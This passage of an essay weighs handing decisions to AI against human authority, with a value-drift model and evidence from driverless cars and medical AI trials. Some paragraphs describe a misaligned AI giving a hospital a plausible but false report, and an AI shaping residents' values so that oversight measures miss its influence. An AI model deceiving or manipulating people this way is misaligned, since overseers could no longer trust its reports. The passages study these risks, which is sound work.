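Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, surveys 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concludes that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. The policies can make matters worse by lending legitimacy to faulty systems and letting agencies and vendors shift the blame to whoever approved the decision. If the AI wrongly takes away the library's funding, residents will blame councillors who had half a minute to notice the mistake. Experiments can measure how often people catch a machine's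 mistakes, but a policy that merely assumes they will is a weak safeguard.

The same thing could happen to a whole country. Ball argues that people can be losing power even while they still vote. As in *Gradual Disempowerment*, the worry is that a state reliably serves people only while it needs them, here as soldiers, police, officials and taxpayers. Replacing any one of these groups with machines looks like ordinary automation, but a government that has replaced them all no longer needs the public's consent. Authority may then belong to a few people rather than to an AI. If a president commands an automated army, a human is still in charge, but that does little to protect everyone else. So anyone defending this position has to specify which people keep authority, rather than just calling for "human control".

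People can also lose control by no longer understanding what they are supposed to control. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within five to twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics or science. This may be too gloomy. Few councillors understand the bond market today, but towns can still borrow money because councillors can ask several experts who understand it and don't all work for the same bank. If the only experts left were copies of the AI system under review, asking a second one would add very little.

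The line between task and authority is weakest where an AI builds its successor. Writing software is one of Amodei's own examples of a task, but an AI that writes the next AI helps to settle what the next one will pursue. Amodei does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously. He says that "we may want limits", but The Straits Times notes that he did not say where they should be. The newspaper also reports that, according to Anthropic's filing to go public, Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September. That figure doesn't show whether people are still in charge. They can be, even when a machine writes nearly all of a project's code, if they choose what to build and can tell whether they got it.

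### Drawing the line case by case

The distinction between delegating a task and giving up authority can be useful even when it isn't sharp. The legal alcohol limit for drivers saves lives, even though nobody becomes dangerous at exactly that limit. Defenders of keeping authority can decide how much to delegate by considering the stakes, whether anyone can undo a mistake, and whether making the decision has value in itself.

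High stakes alone do not mean that a person should decide each case. If a self-driving car had to wait for its passenger's approval before braking for a child in the road, it would hit the child. High stakes do justify more testing beforehand and giving someone the power to take the cars off the road. Amodei's remark about life-critical cases is less alarming than it sounds, because human review often does the least good in emergencies.

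Reversibility is a better guide to which decisions people should make themselves. If a town repairs the wrong road, it can repair the right one next year, but it is unlikely to get back a library it has sold to a developer. So the AI might be free to move repair money but need a vote before it sells a building. Small reversible decisions can still add up to something irreversible. If the AI trims the pool's maintenance a little every year, the building may be beyond saving before anyone has voted to close it. The council therefore needs to review the overall direction of the changes as well as each one.

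Instead of spending 30 seconds on each of the 600 transfers, the finance committee could also use its five hours to study ten of them, picked at random, for half an hour each. If 5% of the transfers are bad, and the committee recognises any bad one it studies, it has a 40% chance of finding at least one in a month and a 95% chance within six months. This won't stop any particular bad transfer, so it suits decisions that the town can undo. But unlike the half-minute approvals, it gives the council a real basis for deciding whether to keep the AI.

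Green recommends a similar shift from overseeing single decisions to overseeing the institution. Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and submit both to public review. Ball would add that when an AI takes high-stakes actions that affect bystanders, someone must be able to trace them to a responsible person or a human-controlled organisation. This ensures that somebody answers for the harm, but it works only if the same person also had the power to stop the action. These safeguards take time, so organisations that adopt them may fall behind rivals that don't.

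On this view, the commuter should choose the destination and let the car do everything else. There is little point in making her watch the road with her hands near a wheel she has not used for a year. A regulator should provide the oversight by studying crash records, and should be able to withdraw the car's approval. The legislature should decide whether to ban people from driving, even if the AI is right about whether to do so.

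The cancer patient can let an AI predict her survival and plan the radiation. She then has days to make one large decision, so she doesn't have the finance committee's problem. She may also leave the choice to the AI, and can change her mind until the treatment begins. Since nobody can undo an operation, the hospital should ask her again just before it. The subtler risk is that the AI decides for her by how it describes the options. "Seven in ten patients are alive after two years" and "three in ten are dead" state the same fact, but may lead her to choose different treatments. A doctor who is free to disagree with the AI is useful here, even if the doctor's predictions are worse.

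In the town, the AI would make forecasts, draft the budget, pay the contractors and move money without a vote, perhaps up to 2% of any department's budget. The council would set the aims and each service's share of the budget, and would vote on anything that closes a service or sells a building. Residents could ask for versions of the budget that the AI had not proposed. The AI's mandate would end every few years unless the council renewed it, and someone on the staff would still have to know how to write a budget without the AI.

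If the AI reports that keeping the pool open means repairing four fewer kilometres of road a year, and the council keeps the pool, the AI should carry out the decision. The council may be mistaken about what makes a good town, but it has the right to make that mistake. If the council instead insists that tax receipts will rise by 10% when the AI forecasts a fall, its right to govern does not make its forecast any more accurate. It would still have the right to overrule the AI's forecast, but would be foolish to do so.

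## A worked calculation of when handing over pays

A council that can dismiss its AI still has to judge whether to use it and when to stop. Aghion and Tirole (1997) study a similar choice between bosses and employees in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A boss who knows little about a project will usually approve what a well-informed subordinate proposes, if their aims are similar enough, because the boss's own choice would probably be worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority, like the AI whose recommended budget the council accepts six years running. Giving the subordinate formal authority too encourages them to look harder for good projects, but the boss loses some control.

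*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares delegating a decision to a better-informed agent with asking the agent for advice and then deciding. It finds that the boss should delegate as long as the conflict between the boss's aims and the agent's is small relative to the boss's uncertainty. Keeping a veto typically leaves the boss worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. This is an argument against a council approving each of the AI's decisions, but a weaker one against the council setting the AI's aims, because changing the aims reduces the conflict itself.

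### Effort and obedience

Working beside a good AI may change how hard people try. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adds an AI to Aghion and Tirole's model. Without effort, the AI finds the best project with some probability. An employee can also find a good project, but only with effort. If the AI has the final say, that effort makes a difference only when the AI fails, so the better the AI gets, the more the employee is tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel".

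In a simple version of their equations, the best project is worth 100 to a town and the finance officer's favourite is worth 80. Without an AI, the officer makes a full effort and the town gets 80. An AI that finds the best project half the time brings in 50 on average, but the officer now makes half the effort and adds only 20, so the town gets 70. The AI has to succeed three times in four before the town gets 80 again. An organisation may therefore prefer a less reliable AI than it could have, or even one whose recommendations its employees dislike, so that they work harder to avoid them. The problem disappears if the AI is perfect, because nobody's effort is then needed.

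*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) is an early formal model of the trade-off between obedience and performance. A robot learns a person's preferences from their orders, and the person knows what they want but sometimes gives a poor order. *Obedience* is the probability that the robot follows an order. *Autonomy advantage* is the extra reward it earns, on average, compared with always obeying. A robot that acts on its best estimate of the person's preferences does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and better if the person is not perfectly rational. It eventually learns to follow only the orders that are right.

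The result can reverse if the robot's model omits something the person cares about. In simulations, such robots disobeyed too often and could do worse than blindly obedient ones, whereas robots whose models included irrelevant things still did better than obedient ones. Milli and colleagues propose a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks whether its model can explain them. If it often can't, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until then.

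Their model assumes that the person's preferences don't change. A robot that learned a town's preferences perfectly in 1990 could still be wrong about them in 2020, and the trial period would not have revealed this.

### A model with changing values

A small calculation can add value change. The numbers are invented, so only the comparisons between them matter.

In this example, every possible budget is a point on a line, and one of those points is the residents' ideal budget. In a typical year, the council misses the ideal by 3 units, through poor forecasts and waste, and the AI misses it by 1. The loss is the square of the miss, because large mistakes usually do disproportionate harm. So the yearly loss is 9 when the council decides and 1 when the AI does.

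The AI keeps aiming at the residents' ideal from the year of the handover, while their ideal moves. Its yearly loss is therefore 1 plus the squared gap between the old ideal and the current one. The squared gap grows by 0.5 a year on average, as it would if the ideal took a step of about 0.7 units each year in a random direction. After *t* years, the AI's expected yearly loss is 1 + 0.5*t*. The council's loss stays at 9, because its members' values change along with the residents'.

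The AI's loss is 8 units lower than the council's at first, 3 units lower after ten years, and equal to it after 16. By then, 8 of the AI's 9 units of loss come from outdated aims. Even an AI that made no mistakes of its own would stay ahead of the council for only two more years, so building a more competent AI does little to solve the problem of changing values.

### One change at a time

If the residents value deciding for themselves at 3 a year, the AI has to beat the council by more than 3, which it does only until year 10. If they value it at 8 or more, the town should never hand over, because the AI never beats the council by more than 8. Someone can hold this view without doubting the AI's competence, and they might change their mind if the council were worse. If the council missed by 5 units, its loss would be 25, and someone who values deciding at 8 should accept the AI for up to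 32 years.

The direction of value change matters too. Steps in random directions partly cancel out, but values may move steadily one way, as when a town wants more trees and fewer car parks every year. At 0.5 units a year, the squared gap is 0.25*t*², which reaches 8 after about 5.7 years. Both patterns produce the same squared gap after two years, so the town would have trouble telling from early experience which one it faces. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses both patterns in a much more detailed model of people and their AI assistants.

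The town could also realign the AI every four years. The squared gap would then rise from 0 to 2 before each reset and average 1, for a lasting gain of 7 a year. If values moved steadily instead, the gain would be about 6.7, so a town that realigns its AI regularly hardly needs to know how values move. If the time and argument spent on each realignment reduced the total gain by 4 units, the yearly gain would fall from 7 to 6, and four years would be the best interval.

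In *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, Alesina and Tabellini (2004) reach a similar conclusion about human officials. An official with a fixed mandate works well while the public's preferences are stable, but may pursue the wrong goal once those preferences change. A natural remedy is to let politicians reset the mandate. The British government, for example, periodically gives the Bank of England an inflation target and lets the bank decide how to meet it.

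The calculation so far assumes that the council keeps up with its residents' values. If it instead acts on their values of ten years ago, its loss rises by 5, to 14, and the AI's loss stays lower until year 26. Callander and Krehbiel (2012), in *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World*, explain how such delays arise. A fixed law's effects change as circumstances change, and a legislature that needs a large majority may be unable to agree on a new law. In their model, legislators can still agree to let an agency adjust policy, because they all dislike large swings in the results.

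This supports handing over to an adaptive AI more strongly than to one with fixed values. Realigning the AI every four years would then gain 12 a year over the slow council. But if the slow council realigned the AI, it would give it values that were already ten years old, and the gain would fall back to 7.

### Stopping in time

The totals below are based on the gap growing smoothly through each year. A positive total means the town does better than it would have without a handover.

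| Case | AI is ahead until | Total if the town stops then | Total after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | Year 16 | 64 | −225 |
| Deciding is worth 3 a year | Year 10 | 25 | −375 |
| Deciding is worth 8 a year | Never | 0 | −625 |
| Values move steadily | Year 5.7 | 30 | About −10,000 |
| The town realigns the AI every 4 years | No limit | Does not apply | About 350 |
| The council lags by 10 years | Year 26 | 169 | 25 |

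In the basic case, a town that stops at year 16 gains 64. If it carries on, the gain is gone by year 32, and an irrevocable handover produces a net loss of 225 after 50 years. The loss of 10,000 is not a realistic estimate, because squared error grows without limit and real harm probably levels off. The last row is the most favorable to handover. If human institutions are slow enough, even an irrevocable handover comes out slightly ahead after 50 years, though not after 53.

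Taking back control may be possible but expensive, for instance if the town has to train people to write budgets again. Aghion and Tirole describe a similar arrangement, *contingent delegation*, in which the boss lets the agent act and intervenes only when the harm is greater than the cost of intervening. In the basic case, a town that has reached year 16 should pay up to 289 to take back control, because it would otherwise lose that much by year 50. But the handover has gained the town only 64 by then, so if taking back control costs 150, the town should pay, even though it would have done better never to hand over.

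### What the model leaves out

The model measures all goods on a single scale, so a kilometre of road and a vote on the swimming pool differ only in amount. Anyone who thinks that no quantity of good roads can make up for losing self-government will reject both the 3 and the 8. A single figure also hides disagreement, since "3 a year" might mean that everyone cares a little or that a few people care a lot.

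The calculation also treats government as one task, although the gap would grow much more slowly for some tasks than for others. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) proves that delegating one kind of decision to an agent can be sensible even if the agent is considerably misaligned, but that being willing to delegate every possible decision requires near-perfect alignment. So it makes more sense to apply the calculation to each task separately than to "AI" as a whole.

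The model also assumes that everyone knows the numbers. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) gives an example in which a hospital knows that 40% of patients need a risky treatment, but not which ones. The hospital scores 1 for treating a patient who needs it and −1 for treating one who does not. An AI receives a new fact that divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and the smaller group contains everyone in need. An aligned AI reports this, so the hospital treats the smaller group and scores an average of 0.4 per patient. A misaligned AI reports that two thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody else does. This fits the known 40%, so the hospital suspects nothing. It treats the larger group, where nobody needs treatment, and scores −0.6, compared with 0 if it had treated nobody.

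The town faces the same kind of risk. A one-in-ten chance that the AI's yearly loss is 81 instead of 1 would cancel the expected gain in the first year. Revocability is also valuable here because the town could limit the damage by dismissing the AI after that year.

The model's most serious omission is the AI's influence on what people value. An AI that halved the rate at which residents' values change, by talking them out of new ideas, would stay ahead until year 32, and this would count as a success in the model. In the equations that Tomašev and colleagues give for one person and one assistant, the assistant learns the person's past values and pulls the person back towards them. At the paper's default settings, the person's values end up 40 time steps behind changing circumstances, compared with 20 without the assistant. Yet the gap between person and assistant is 10 steps however strong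 the pull is, so measuring that gap would not reveal the influence.

There may be no simple fix. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways to define alignment when an AI can change people's preferences and finds that each either risks undesirable influence or makes the AI too cautious.

The model also assumes that the AI's values and people's skills stay constant. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models populations of AIs in which aligned ones can lose ground once human control ends, unless people keep giving them an advantage. If the AI's values drifted as much as the residents' do, and independently of them, the squared gap would grow by 1 a year and the AI would be ahead only until year 8. People may also get worse at a job they no longer do. If the council's loss rose to 12 for this reason, the AI would stay ahead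 until year 22, but only because the handover had made the council worse at the job.

### Four disputed quantities

The positions on handing over disagree about four quantities:

- how much better the AI does than people
- how much deciding for ourselves is worth
- how fast the AI's values and people's values come apart
- what it costs to take back control

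## Evidence on whether AI does better and what human involvement adds

Researchers have measured the first of these four quantities, how much better AI does than people, for the longest. Psychologists began comparing experts with formulas well before computers could do much. Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about twenty studies of forecasts, such as whether a parolee would reoffend or a student would do well. In nearly all of them, a simple formula that combined a few recorded facts did at least as well as a trained expert. William Grove and colleagues found much the same in 2000, when they pooled the results of 136 studies in a meta-analysis. Of these, 63 clearly favoured the formula, 8 favoured the expert, and 65 were roughly a tie.

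The formulas probably did well partly because they treat the same facts the same way every time, whereas an expert who is tired or has just seen a memorable case may not. Machines can beat people at prediction, but driving a car or running a town also requires acting on predictions, and a system that predicts well may still act badly.

### Driving

The best evidence that AI can do an everyday task better than people comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), the latest peer-reviewed study, covers 56.7 million miles driven with nobody behind the wheel. It compares the cars' crash rate with a human rate calculated from police reports and the distance people drive. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, the cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer crashes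 with pedestrians and 96% fewer at intersections.

Waymo's regularly updated web page, *Safety Impact*, extends the comparison to 271.3 million miles by June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 crashes that injured someone per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. The rate of crashes that seriously injured or killed someone was 95% lower. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an early study of 7.1 million miles that found 80% fewer injury crashes, so the estimate has changed little while the distance has grown almost fortyfold.

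The comparison seems reasonably fair. It leaves out motorways and adjusts for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. People fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police, while Waymo has to report all of its own to the regulator. The benchmark for injuries of any kind corrects for this difference, but the one for serious injuries doesn't, so if anything it makes human drivers look safer than they are.

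Waymo has an interest in the result, but insurance claims, which other people make, also support it. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million miles that found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Compared with people driving new cars with modern safety aids, the reductions were still 86% and 90%.

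Waymo's system drives better than people in the cities where it operates, but some other driverless systems drive much worse than people do. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. It crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver.

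### Breast screening and diagnosis

Medical studies can provide stronger evidence than traffic statistics because researchers can assign patients or doctors at random. The largest such test of AI in breast screening is the Swedish MASAI trial, with 105,934 women. Normally, two radiologists read each scan. According to Lund University, the AI used in the trial gave each scan in its group a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

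*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it, and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. The AI group also had slightly fewer *interval cancers*, which come to light between screenings (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76). That difference could easily be chance, and the trial's lead author told Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that the study was not large enough to show that AI was superior on this measure. The trial does show that AI increased detection and reduced reading work without causing more cancers to be missed.

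However, MASAI did not test AI alone, because at least one radiologist still read every scan. It supports using AI to decide which scans need a second reader, a smaller step than replacing both readers. Sánchez also describes a fully automated system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist. In a trial with 900 people, it caught 87% of those who had the disease and cleared 91% of those who did not. These results met the American regulator's targets but do not show how the system compares with doctors.

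Diagnosing a patient from a history, an examination and test results is more open-ended. In a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, doctors who could consult the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases, only slightly more than the 74% scored by doctors who could not. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues suspected that the doctors needed a better way of working with the model. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, they gave 70 doctors the same cases and a version of GPT-4 that compared its diagnoses with the doctor's and criticised both. Doctors scored 75% alone, 82% if they answered first and then consulted the AI, and 85% if the AI went first. The AI alone averaged 87%. According to the trial's preprint, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), the 87% comes from only 30 of the AI's answers, and the gap between the AI and the pairs could be chance.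 The new method clearly improved the doctors' scores, but the trial doesn't establish whether adding a doctor improves on the AI alone.

The trial also found that the AI was more likely to repeat a doctor's diagnoses if it saw them before giving its own. The designers had instructed it to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer. In a sample of cases where it received that answer along with the case, its own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it went first. A doctor who takes the AI's agreement as confirmation may only be seeing their own diagnoses repeated.

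Both trials used versions of GPT-4, which newer models have long surpassed, so their results probably understate how well AI can now do alone on such cases.

### What a person adds

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the pairs did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. On a test where scores typically vary by 10 points around the average, that is a little over 2 points.

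The average hides a sharp split. Where people were better than the AI, the pair beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54. Two tasks from a single experiment, with the same design and an equally accurate AI, show the pattern, and the diagnosis trials fit it too:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
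| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Diagnosing written cases, 2024 trial (medians) | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Diagnosing written cases, later trial | 75% | 87% | 82% or 85% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In over 95% of the arrangements they studied, a person made the final decision, so the result depended on how well that person judged when to trust the AI. The town engineer with 100 bridges to assess also made the final decision, and someone who is worse than the AI at assessing bridges will probably also be bad at judging when to overrule it.

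Pairing people with AI lowered performance when the task was to choose among fixed options. It seemed to improve performance when the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, but there were too few of those experiments to be sure.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) published a much larger update in *AutoAnalysis* in October 2026. AI agents did nearly all the work of finding and reading the studies, and the authors checked samples of it. The update covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the first analysis, and finds the same pattern. Human-AI pairs did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 54 experiments and shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers, so it is too early to say that the loss is growing. But if the pattern holds, giving a person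 the final decision in every case will reduce accuracy more as AI overtakes people at more tasks.

Human-AI pairs did better when each handled different parts of the job. This finding is exploratory, because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. It fits with MASAI, where the AI sorted the scans and the radiologists made the diagnoses.

A study of radiologists helps explain why sharing a single decision is so hard. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's predictions and sometimes with the patient's history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, but its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, because confident predictions raised it and uncertain ones lowered it. The patient's history, which the AI didn't have, did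 improve their accuracy, so the radiologists had useful information to add.

When the radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own, they gave the AI's too little weight. They also treated the two as independent when both came largely from the same X-ray, so they counted much of the same evidence twice. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of the study, proposes in *Third annual transplant AI symposium* that the AI read the cases it is confident about and doctors read the rest, seeing the AI's prediction only when they are unsure.

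In *A Better Way to Think About AI*, an essay in *The Atlantic*, Autor and Manyika (2025) use the radiologist study to argue that developers should build AI to work with experts instead of replacing them. They write that the radiologists' accuracy "declined" with AI, but it stayed about the same. Their explanation is that a tool built to do the whole job is hard to work with, because a doctor who disagrees with it cannot ask why. That is plausible, and they cite a study of 2,133 medical cases in which doctors and AI together were more accurate than either alone. But the radiologist study better supports dividing the cases between radiologists and AI than having them work on each one together.

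Having the AI give reasons may not solve the problem either. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that AI raised 46 doctors' accuracy from 71% to 83%. Supporting citations made the doctors trust the AI's advice more, but didn't make them better at telling good advice from bad. When the advice came with a citation, doctors who had been wrong accepted correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34%, while doctors who had been right rejected wrong advice only 35% of the time, down from 92%.

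This evidence counts against having a person approve every decision, which is how many organisations meet their legal duties of oversight. The experiments didn't test whether people should set the AI's aims, since none of them let participants choose what counted as a correct answer. They also measured only accuracy, and a hospital may want a doctor involved for other reasons, such as having someone accountable for the decision.

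### What the scores can miss

Even a fair comparison often measures a proxy for what people care about. Women attend screening to avoid dying of cancer, but MASAI counted cancers and did not measure deaths. Some of the extra cancers may have been so slow-growing that they would never have caused harm, and the trial did not measure that either. The radiologist study counted a diagnosis as correct if it matched the view of five senior radiologists.

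A trial in Kenya shows that AI can improve expert ratings of care without measurably improving patients' health. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes how 16 clinics treated more than 9,600 patients, with or without an AI that advised the clinicians. Independent experts, who did not know who had used the AI, rated notes and treatment plans higher when clinicians had used it. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the AI and 2.0% without it, essentially the same rate. Most of these patients would have recovered anyway, so better plans had little room to help, and a trial might need over 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths or hospital stays.

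Another problem is that people often see the outcome only of the choice they made. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues faced this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail in New York City. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and an algorithm can be trained on court records to predict who will fail to return to court. But the records show this only for defendants whom judges released. Suppose two young men have identical files, and the judge releases the one whose family has come to court and jails the other. If the first man returns, the algorithm will learn to predict that men with such files will return to court. That prediction may be wrong for the second man, but nobody can check it because he was never released.

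Kleinberg and colleagues partly got round this by comparing strict and lenient judges who see similar defendants. They started with the people whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes they knew. They then let the algorithm choose which of these people to jail as well, until it had jailed as many as a strict judge would. The algorithm chose better than the strict judges did. In a simulation of the whole system, it could cut missed court dates by up to 25% without jailing more people, or jail up to 42% fewer people without more missed dates. These gains are only simulated, and returning to court is a proxy for a good decision, since judges may also care about fairness or about what jail does to a defendant's family.

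Observed averages can also miss rare disasters. Suppose an AI saves a town £1 million a year but has a 1% chance each year of a mistake that costs £200 million. The expected result is a loss of £1 million a year, yet about nine in ten towns using it would see only savings for a decade. Waymo's record has a milder form of this problem, since it so far provides strong evidence about injuries but much less about deaths. At the American average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about three fatal accidents over the distance Waymo has driven.

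Autor and Manyika cite the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The plane's airspeed sensors iced over, and the autopilot switched itself off as designed. The startled crew, who had little recent practice flying by hand, stalled a plane in working order, and everyone on board died. Thousands of smooth flights on autopilot had given little warning of how the system would fail.

Machines that run the same software also make the same mistakes. If two radiologists each miss 20 cancers in 100, and their misses are unrelated, together they miss only about 4, whereas two copies of an AI that misses 20 still miss 20. Real radiologists' misses overlap more than this because some tumours are hard for anyone to see, but they don't overlap completely. Sánchez discusses a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hospitals were already using when an outside team tested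 it. Given one patient who would develop sepsis and one who would not, the model ranked the right one higher only 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Hundreds of American hospitals used this model, so its mistakes could endanger many more patients than those of a bad doctor at one hospital.

An AI may also perform differently on the job than it did in testing, and it may do some parts of the job better than others. If a council's budget system did excellent work on roads but subtly poor work on a policy it had been trained to avoid, the council would probably blame the policy rather than the system.

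### Which tasks the evidence covers

The claim that AI does better is well supported when a task comes up thousands of times, people agree on what a good result is, the result is known soon, and somebody has compared the AI with people under similar conditions. Waymo's driving meets all four criteria. Many predictions from records meet most of them, and so does sorting breast scans, as long as a radiologist still reads the scans. AI scores well on written diagnostic cases, but there is little evidence from real patients. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found only ten peer-reviewed studies that met their standards and compared clinicians with and without language models. For the cancer patient choosing between treatments, researchers could test an AI's forecast of her survival, but no trial can establish how many months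 of life it is worth giving up to attend a wedding.

Governing meets almost none of the conditions. A town adopts one budget a year, and nobody learns what the rejected budgets would have done, so every decision has the bail judge's problem. The effects of closing a school may take twenty years to appear, and by then many other things have changed. Autor and Manyika describe expert decisions as "high-stakes, one-off choices" whose right answer is often unknowable, and governments make such choices all the time. Residents also disagree about what a good result would be, so any score would be a proxy that some of them reject.

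Researchers could run a partial test by letting an AI write the budget for five years in a random half of 200 willing towns, then comparing the two groups' roads, taxes and resident satisfaction. Such a trial would be well worth doing, and it might show that councils waste a great deal of money. But it would only test delegation, because every town could stop when it liked. It could not show how an AI would govern once nobody could dismiss it, or how well it would serve residents whose values had changed over thirty years. And if all 100 AI-run towns used the same system, a rare flaw in it might cause no harm during the trial and later harm every town at once.

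Nobody has tested whether an AI would govern better than a council, so supporters of handing government to an AI cannot cite Waymo's safety record, or any other comparison made so far, as evidence for it. The lack of a test also does not show that councils govern better.

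## Evidence on how values change and whether AI can follow them

How soon an AI would stop reflecting the values of the people it serves depends on how fast those values change, how quickly the AI adapts, and how much the AI itself changes what people want. Researchers have measured all three, but never for an AI that governs people.

### Fast, slow and reversing change

Few attitudes have changed as fast as Americans' views on same-sex marriage. In 1996 only 27% of US adults thought it should be legal, according to Gallup polls cited by Fortune (2026). Support reached 71% in 2022 and 2023, but FOX 7 Austin's *Support for same-sex marriage hits new low, poll shows* puts it at 65% in May 2026. Support rose by about 1.7 points a year from 1996 to 2022, then fell by six points between 2023 and 2026. Gallup interviewed only 1,001 people for the latest poll, so chance may explain part of the fall,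 but support had also fallen in the two polls before it.

Americans' views on abortion hardly changed for much longer than that before they shifted. In 1975, 21% told Gallup that abortion should be legal under any circumstances, 54% under some and 22% under none. In 2019, after 44 years of bitter argument, the figures were 25%, 53% and 21%. But by 2024, two years after the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, 35% wanted it legal under any circumstances and 12% under none. A long period of stability is therefore weak evidence that an attitude will last.

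The World Values Survey has had seven waves since 1981, the latest covering 66 countries and regions, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025). Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, used the survey to trace values in 40 countries between about 1999 and 2023. They placed each country on a map with two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from a focus on economic and physical security to a focus on tolerance and self-expression.

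Values moved fairly steadily in one direction in ten countries, including Germany and Brazil. They reversed direction in six, including India and Japan, and barely changed in four, including Russia and the Philippines. The surveys could not establish the pattern in the other 20. The calculation of when handing over to AI is worthwhile gave very different results for values that change steadily and values that wander, and a town would probably not know which kind it had even after twenty years of polling.

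### Changed minds and new generations

A society's values can change because people change their minds or because the young replace the old. An AI assistant that serves one person only has to follow that person's changes of mind, while an AI that runs a town has to follow both kinds of change. Even if it accurately tracked the values of every current resident, it could stop reflecting the town's values as those residents died and others took their place.

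In the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, support for same-sex marriage rose from about 12% in 1988 to 46% in 2010. The sociologist Dawn Baunach attributed roughly two thirds of the rise to people changing their minds and the rest to new generations. More recently, support among Republicans has fallen from 55% in 2021 to 37% now, Fortune reports, which is too fast to be generational. The views of Democrats and independents have been largely stable. Some of that fall may come from people changing party rather than changing their minds.

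Most attitudes seem to be more stable. Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey, in "Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data" (2020), examined 183 survey questions that the same people answered three times over four years. People who changed their answer usually went back to the old one later. Lasting changes were somewhat more common among the young and on high-profile issues. If that is right, most of a town's values change only as fast as its population turns over, and an AI would take decades to become badly out of date. But the exceptions tend to be the issues that people most want their government to get right.

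### Whether institutions keep up

The case for human control assumes that human institutions follow people's values, and the US Constitution mostly hasn't. An amendment normally needs approval from two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. Members of Congress have proposed more than 11,000 amendments, and 27 have been ratified. The last one proposed and ratified within a generation lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971. (The one ratified in 1992 was proposed in 1789.) Nearly three of Jefferson's nineteen-year generations have passed since 1971.

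Courts and legislatures can move faster. Gallup first found majority support for same-sex marriage in 2011, and four years later the Supreme Court issued the ruling that brought national recognition, according to Star Observer's *Support For Same-Sex Marriage Drops In The US After Years Of Growth*. On other questions the law lags much longer. "The Democratic Deficit in the States" (2012), by Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, compared 39 policies with public opinion in each American state and found that policy matched majority opinion only about half the time.

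Sometimes the law changes before public opinion does. When the Supreme Court struck down the remaining bans on interracial marriage in 1967, about one American in five approved of such marriages, and most did not approve until the 1990s. A government that followed public opinion would have kept the bans for another generation.

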